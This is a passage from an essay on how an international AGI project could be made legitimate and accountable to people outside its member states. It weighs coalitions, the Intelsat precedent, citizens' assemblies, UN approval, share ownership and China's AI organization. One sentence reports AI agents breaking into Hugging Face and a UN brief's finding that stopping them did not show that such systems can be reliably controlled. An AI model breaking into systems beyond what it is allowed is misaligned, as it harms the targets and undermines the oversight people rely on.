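Forethought gives another reason for not including every country, which is that avoiding autocracy matters far more than including everyone. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

Forethought is measuring moral diversity because it wants people with many different moral views to have a say in the future, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and they have to compromise. Counting people in powers of ten makes some sense for this purpose, because the second person to join a discussion usually adds more than the millionth. But diversity also depends on who the people are. The nine founders include no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and none with a Muslim majority.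 A thousand people chosen at random worldwide might represent the range of human moral views better than those nine governments.

Orders of magnitude give absurd results as a measure of who has authorized the project. Giving women the vote roughly doubled a country's electorate, a gain of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. Replacing a dictator with a democracy of a hundred million voters is a gain of eight, more than twenty times as much. Sharing the dictator's power among 10,000 party officials would be a gain of four, half as much as democracy.

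A person without a say has the same complaint no matter how many other people have a say. Measured instead by the number of people with a say, moving from one ruler to a hundred million people adds about a hundred million, and moving from there to eight billion adds another 7.9 billion.

Forethought also points out that most beings who matter morally will live in the future, so neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent them. But if this made excluding Kenyans unimportant, it would make excluding Americans unimportant too.

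### Support for strong leaders

Forethought also worries that global democracy would increase the risk of authoritarianism. It reports that 64% of people in a 24-country survey thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the eight countries it considers most likely to join an AGI project.

Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) describes the survey. Pew counted people who approved of military rule, a leader who can ignore parliament and the courts, or both. The median Pew reported across the 24 countries was 31%, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population, in which case India alone accounts for more than half of it. China wasn't in the survey, so these figures are better evidence of the risk of including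 India, which holds competitive elections, than of the risk of including dictatorships.

Weighting by population is reasonable for estimating how a world electorate would vote. But Pew asked people how to govern their own country, and an Indian who wants a strong Indian leader may not want a strong foreign one. Pew also asked what would improve democracy, and no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it.

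The worry has some basis, because support for authoritarian rule was higher in countries where fewer people thought it important that opposition parties can operate freely. But democracies don't usually take away people's votes because of such opinions. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes approved of at least one of the two authoritarian systems, compared with 27% of those with higher incomes, and few people would conclude that poorer Britons shouldn't vote. Courts and supermajority rules are a better protection than excluding voters.

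### The satellite precedent

Forethought's model for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone in the early 1960s, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a shared system would make better propaganda than an American one.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that in 1964 the United States signed the interim Intelsat agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Votes depended on estimated telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of them, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

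Important decisions also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the Americans had to win some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

In return for these favorable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Talks began in 1969, the year the network reached every inhabited continent, and the permanent terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40%, moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. By accepting them, the United States showed that a dominant country can keep a promise to give up control.

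The United States had good reasons to keep this promise. Everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and the network needed ground stations in other countries. Forethought recognizes that the United States might be less willing to make such a deal if its lead in AI were growing. If the project had decisive control, nobody could make it renegotiate.

Forethought's draft treaty would require a permanent arrangement by 2045 or within five years after AGI is developed, whichever came first. The fixed date helps, but five years after AGI may be too late if, as Forethought fears, the project could gain decisive control much sooner. To make the promise as reliable as Intelsat's, the members would have to agree on permanent terms while other countries could still resist.

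### Ryan's objection and the older debate

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan 2026), a reply to Amodei for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan argues that a closed coalition would lack both verification and legitimacy. A pathogen designed with AI in a non-member country could spread to every member, yet the coalition could see little of what was happening there. Ryan also thinks that people expected to follow rules should help write them, and he complains that developing countries appear in Amodei's coalition only as recipients of benefits. He points out that the nuclear age produced the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected rivals as well as friends.

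But broad membership doesn't guarantee verification. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. The convention had no inspectors, and talks on verification collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Even International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s. Ryan sensibly argues that countries should start designing better inspections early, but a coalition could do some of that work while trying to bring its rivals in.

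Amodei's coalition would be open to newcomers, but they would have to meet standards that others had written, which leaves its legitimacy open to question. Countries that join the European Union also have to accept its existing laws, but as members they vote on new ones. A coalition on AI would need to give new members a similar vote and publish its conditions for entry. The "trusted partners" scheme that the G7 discussed in June never had published conditions.

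People had a similar argument about a league of democracies twenty years ago. In 2006 the Princeton Project on National Security proposed a "Concert of Democracies" and drafted a charter for it, according to Opinio Juris' *Proposal du Jour* (2007). Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay argued for joint action by established democracies in The American Interest's *Democracies of the World Unite* (2007). John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, wanted a League of Democracies, which critics feared would undermine the UN and divide the great powers.

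In *Democracies must work in concert*, Ikenberry and Slaughter (2008) replied that the Concert they had helped to propose should not be an exclusive club. It would give countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa more influence, and they would insist on including China in an enlarged G8. The Concert would also restrain the United States. If Washington had brought its proposal to invade Iraq before a Concert, they argued, opposition from friendly democracies would have carried more weight with the American public.

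The Iraq example is unconvincing. Democracies disagreed about the war in 2003. The British, Spanish, Italian and Australian governments supported it, while the French and German governments opposed it. Americans knew about this disagreement, and their government invaded anyway. A forum can embarrass a powerful member but can't stop it, so control over part of an encrypted model would be a much better check.

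Ikenberry and Slaughter were more persuasive about membership. Adding India to the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal would almost triple the number of people represented and bring in a government with quite different interests. A broader coalition would take longer to form, but it would have a better claim to speak for people outside the rich countries.

### What outsiders would have to agree to

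By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a coalition has one clear advantage over a single country. They presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. The United States would normally fail this test if it imposed worldwide AI rules over the objections of Germany and Japan, but a coalition that included them might pass.

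But they don't think such consent is enough. It makes an institution accountable to people in democracies, who tend to be richer than people elsewhere, and may even make it work against the interests of the world's poorest. Voters' control over the institution is also very indirect. A voter in Osaka would help elect a parliament, which would choose a government, which would send a delegate to a board, which would supervise the company that built the AI.

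When democracies pool their mandates, their coalition has authority over more people and abuse can become less likely, but people outside the coalition still haven't authorized it. The members can agree on safety rules for their own companies, and they may be justified in keeping dangerous technology from others. But they would need the agreement of a non-member such as Indonesia to claim authority over what it builds.

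Forethought proposes seeking something like this agreement by rewarding countries "in good standing," which promise not to train frontier models without the project's permission. These countries would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

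Once the project had decisive control, nobody could punish it for breaking that commitment. The members could make the commitment more credible by building it into the AI. Forethought's draft treaty suggests rules that would keep the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. The members could add a rule against violating outsiders' sovereignty and let foreign experts check it.

The penalty for refusing is harder to defend. Buchanan and Keohane argue that consent must be substantially voluntary to make an institution legitimate, and they doubt that a weak country's membership in the World Trade Organization meets this standard, because staying out costs so much. Losing all AI-related trade could cost Indonesia even more. Indonesia's signature would be better evidence of consent if the country could refuse and still buy ordinary AI services, losing only the benefits that depend on its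 promise.

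## Ways to give non-citizens a say

A government such as Indonesia's can sign a treaty agreeing to another state's control of AI, but Indonesians would also need a way to hold that state accountable for what it does afterwards. Political scientists call this external accountability, meaning that a government answers to people outside its electorate.

### What it takes to hold a state to account

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) explains that people who hold a government to account need a standard to judge it by, information about what it did, and a sanction to impose if it fell short. They also need the right to judge it. On one view, that right belongs to the people who entrusted the government with its power, and on another it belongs to the people its actions affect.

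In a national election, the people who grant power and the people affected by its use are mostly the same, so nobody has to choose which group the government should answer to. Across borders, the two groups differ. The World Bank answers mainly to the governments that fund it, and its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to leave after he antagonized Washington. Poor villagers who live with the results of the Bank's loans have no such power over its officials.

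Grant and Keohane find that very powerful democracies consistently face only two kinds of accountability to outsiders: criticism from other governments and damage to their reputation. Neither stopped the United States from invading Iraq in March 2003. The threat of economic harm was more effective that December, when President George W. Bush dropped his steel tariffs after the World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled them illegal and the European Union was about to retaliate with tariffs on some $2 billion of American goods.

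Even this kind of accountability depended on American cooperation. The United States later blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. A country that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing.

Buchanan and Keohane ask more of a global institution than the consent of democracies. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and it must broadly do what it claims to do. Outsiders can seldom check these things, so the institution must publish the information they need, explain its controversial decisions, and let people challenge its goals and its choice of whom to answer to. If it refuses, outsiders have reason to distrust it, as they would a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the engine.

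These two accounts suggest three tests for any arrangement that is supposed to give people abroad a say:

- Can they authorize the steward before it takes control, or refuse to?
- Can they contest its decisions and get bad ones changed?
- Can they remove the steward, or switch to another?

A patient normally has all three powers over a surgeon. She consents to the operation, can complain if it goes badly and can find another surgeon. Losing one of these powers matters less if she keeps the others.

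### Consulting foreigners before deciding

The most modest proposal is a duty to consult. Before adopting an AI rule that affected people abroad, the US government would publish a draft, let anyone comment for perhaps sixty days, and answer the main objections when it issued the final rule. American agencies already do this for most regulations, and foreigners may comment too. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the procedure for global institutions. A duty to consult would also let courts enforce the duty to hear foreigners that Eyal Benvenisti describes. But Congress has exempted export controls from the comment requirement, so the Commerce Department can choose whether to ask for comments on them.

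Europe's experience shows the limits of consultation. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that could seriously pollute its neighbors must notify them and let their citizens comment. In 2016 the committee that monitors the treaty found that Britain had broken it by not notifying possibly affected countries about a new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point. Britain then consulted them and went ahead with the plant.

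Consultation therefore lets people contest a decision, but not authorize or remove the government that makes it. It would give foreigners more influence if they could ask an American court to send back a rule when the agency that wrote it ignored their objections, as American companies can. Companies and rich countries would still write most of the comments, because they have more lawyers.

Officials will object that they can't wait sixty days when a model is helping someone attack hospitals. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* answers this well by proposing to set the limits of emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. The proposal is for citizens' assemblies, but it would work for consultation too. Foreign governments and hospitals could help write a standing rule that lets the Commerce Department suspend a model within hours,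 exempts essential services, and ends the suspension after two weeks unless officials publish their reasons and hear objections. Under such a rule, the June 2026 order could have taken effect just as fast, but foreign users would have known when it would end and how to challenge it.

### Foreign seats in national bodies

Foreigners would have more influence if some of them helped make the decisions. For example, Congress could create a commission to license frontier models and reserve three of its nine seats for members that other countries choose.

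The all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, is a poor guide to who should get seats on a commission. As Grant and Keohane point out, it would let everyone who buys gasoline take part in OPEC's meetings. But one commission member could represent many of the people affected, just as one director at the International Monetary Fund can speak for more than a dozen African countries.

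France tried something similar on a larger scale. In 1945 it gave its overseas territories about a tenth of the seats in the assembly that was to write a new constitution, though settlers chose some of those members. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, a member from Ivory Coast, proposed a law to abolish forced labor in the colonies, and the assembly passed it in April 1946. Africans had very few votes, but they won this major reform because enough French members agreed with them once someone raised the matter.

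They could not get seats in proportion to their numbers. That August, the former prime minister Édouard Herriot warned that equal representation would make France "the colony of its former colonies." Americans would probably react the same way to a commission that foreigners could control.

A few foreign members could contest decisions, but the Americans could outvote them and Congress could abolish their seats. Officials might also withhold secret test results from them. A veto over a few specific acts, such as cutting off foreign hospitals' access, would give these members much more power.

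### A global citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In late 2021, the organizers of the first Global Assembly brought together 100 people from 49 countries to discuss the climate crisis. They met online for 68 hours, and local hosts helped with translation and internet access. The members presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but the negotiators had no duty to respond.

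In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed an assembly on AI that would be independent of laboratories and governments. They compare the AI race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They all prefer the stag and settle for a hare only if they stop trusting the others.

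Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while the other country races is worth 0. A country should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang think inspections and a witness whom both sides believe could make each country more confident that the other will slow down. Beijing would have little reason to trust inspections by evaluators hired by American laboratories. An independent assembly might be more credible.

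This works only if both countries prefer the stag. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." If racing ahead while the other country slows down is worth 12, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, and no witness can change that. So the proposal depends on persuading leaders that a lead is worth less than they think. An assembly might help persuade them, but that would be much harder than vouching for inspections.

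Landemore had outlined a broader plan a month earlier in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. Smaller groups would then debate the results online. If time allowed, national assemblies would follow, and the UN would convene a global one to approve or change the text. The result would be a "constitution" for AI with about the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments face some consequences for ignoring it.

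Parts of this are clearly feasible. Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions in 2022, and in 2025 Anthropic interviewed almost 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But the companies don't have to act on the answers. Landemore complains that Anthropic still had a small internal team write the latest constitution for its Claude models, with advice from a few outside experts. She also admits that a chatbot survey would have limited legitimacy, partly because the models that summarize the answers tend to understate moral differences around the world.

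The usual objection to assemblies is that they are too small. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's population, so a simple lottery for 100 seats would have an even chance of selecting no Kenyans. An assembly of 1,000 would have about seven. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could widen participation by sorting comments from far more people than can meet, although these tools would have the flaw that worries Landemore.

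A bigger assembly would still lack authority of its own. A Kenyan who wasn't picked did not choose the members and can't dismiss them. Jurors aren't elected either, but they get their authority from laws that voters can change. A global assembly would need a mandate from somewhere else, such as a treaty that required governments to answer its recommendations or put them to a vote. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build citizens' deliberation into the UN's talks on AI, would at least give assemblies an official audience if it succeeded.

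An assembly that meets for eleven weeks also disbands too soon to hold a government to its promises. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to lotteries and deliberation and too little to lasting publics. Parties, unions and newspapers last long enough to keep track of a broken promise and campaign against the government that broke it.

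### Approval through the United Nations

At the end of 2026 the UN has two new institutions for AI, and neither can approve or forbid anything. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts from all regions that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel issued a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, which António Guterres described as independent science "available to every government," according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The brief found that stopping those agents gave no assurance that people can reliably control such systems.

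The other institution is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists what Guterres announced there, including a global fund for AI and a pledge on child safety. His successor will have to carry out these plans. The Center on International Cooperation (2026) reports in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* that new co-chairs are preparing the next meeting.

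Both institutions are useful even without power. A UN study cited in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) found that all seven G7 countries belonged to every one of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. The panel gives those excluded countries some of the information needed for accountability, as long as they trust it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

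The UN General Assembly could vote on whether a country or coalition may hold decisive control of AI, on what terms and for how long. This would come closest to authorization by the whole world, but many of the governments voting would not represent their people. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government can't pass on legitimacy it doesn't have, so an illegitimate government's consent can't make an institution legitimate. They also reject requiring every state to agree, because that would give tyrannies a veto.

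This objection is strong against UN authorization but much weaker against using the UN to contest decisions. Vietnamese voters never freely elected their government, so it can't accept American control on their behalf. It can still complain that an American order has cut off Vietnamese hospitals, because the truth of that complaint doesn't depend on who makes it. For authorization, the UN could require two majorities, one of all member states and one of those with freely elected governments. Autocracies could then help block a steward but could not install one by themselves.

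The UN has also tried to remove a steward. South Africa ruled South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. In 1966 the General Assembly ended the mandate because South Africa had failed to fulfill it, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa had to leave. South Africa kept control until Namibia became independent in 1990, 24 years after losing its right to the territory. South Africa's government was much weaker than one with decisive control of AI would be.

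### Selling shares to the world

In 2025, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, suggested an "open global investment" model. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or force out foreign owners. Some data centers would be abroad, where other governments could take them over as a last resort if the host broke its promise.

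Bostrom's main argument is that this could happen, because it is close to how AI companies already work and relies on property law that many powerful people want to protect. He also argues that it would be fairer than a US government-owned project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, shared an AI project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's stocks, which is slightly less unequal.

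Shareholding gives many more people abroad a stake, but it could leave control with fewer people than a national project would. In a national project with equal votes, a majority would be about 2.1% of humanity. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger share of its stocks, so under Bostrom's model they might be able to outvote everyone else.

Bostrom knows that poor people would have very little influence, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. That would be expensive. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in September. At that valuation, 1% of Anthropic alone could cost $20 billion, more than half of what Kenya's government spends in a year.

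The votes might not carry much influence either. In one version of the model, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares, some of which could go to founders, have 1,000. If founders held special shares making up 1% of the total and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would like voting rights to be widely spread, but founders have extra votes at many technology companies.

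Share ownership is, in principle, the only one of these mechanisms that gives foreigners a routine way to remove decision-makers, because shareholders can replace a company's directors. But they can't replace the government that regulates the company. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar had invested in Anthropic before the June 2026 order, and both countries' citizens still lost access to its models like everyone else. Grant and Keohane add that shareholders are a poor substitute for external accountability because they mainly want profits. For example, a Kenyan pension fund might profit from a company that overcharged Kenyan hospitals.

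### China's offer

China presents itself as the country that would let others help write the rules for AI. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that when Xi Jinping announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, he also promoted open-source AI and accused unnamed countries of having "overstretched" the idea of national security. *Charting global governance for AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, complains that AI's influence on what billions of people watch and think has remarkably little international oversight.

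The new organization is supposed to standardize AI rules around the world. Its founding members chose to join, which gives it some authorization, but only from governments and only on their own behalf. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the consent of the unelected governments adds nothing. People living under those governments would have no more say over a laboratory in Beijing than Kenyans have over one in California.

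The organization would pass the second test only if its members could make China change a decision about Chinese AI. Joint standards for everyone else would not be enough. Outsiders would also have no independent Chinese courts or newspapers to help them. China's domestic rules focus on harm to consumers, children and businesses rather than on catastrophic risks.

China does better on the third test because of its open models. A hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded one can keep using it even if Beijing later objects. Fable's foreign users had no such protection in June. The protection is limited, because the hospital needs chips to run the model and China could stop publishing new models. Nobody can withdraw a published model from criminals, either.

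### What a leading state might accept

| Mechanism | Authorize the steward? | Contest its decisions? | Remove or replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | No | Yes, but weakly unless a court enforces it | No |
| Foreign seats | No | Yes, from a minority position | No |
| Global citizens' assembly | Only with a mandate from elsewhere | Yes, by public criticism | No |
| UN approval | Yes, but many governments don't represent their people | Yes | On paper |
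| Foreign shareholders | Investors only | Investors only | Company directors, but not the government |
| China's organization | Member governments only | Only if its rules can bind China | Partly, through open models |

The leading state has the least reason to accept the mechanisms that would give outsiders the most power. The current US government resists even mild mechanisms. When Bernie Sanders invited Chinese scientists to a discussion in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for letting foreigners "tell the United States how to regulate AI." In September, Trump and the heads of the big AI companies signed a "morally binding" pact under which auditors would report to the companies' own boards. Görgen points out that no public authority would receive the reports, and that the rest of the world was absent when the signatories agreed to the pact.

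Outsiders are more likely to get a say if they have something to offer or withhold. Grant and Keohane think sanctions can work without a world government if many countries have the means and a strong reason to impose them, as in trade. The European Union could refuse to admit American models to its market of 450 million people unless Washington promised European users notice and a hearing before cutting them off. The EU has won concessions on surveillance this way before.

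Kenya couldn't make that demand alone, but the African Union's members have about 1.5 billion people. They could also buy from more than one supplier and require each to keep essential services running during a dispute. A supplier that refused could lose the contracts to a rival. African governments could impose that sanction without Washington's permission.
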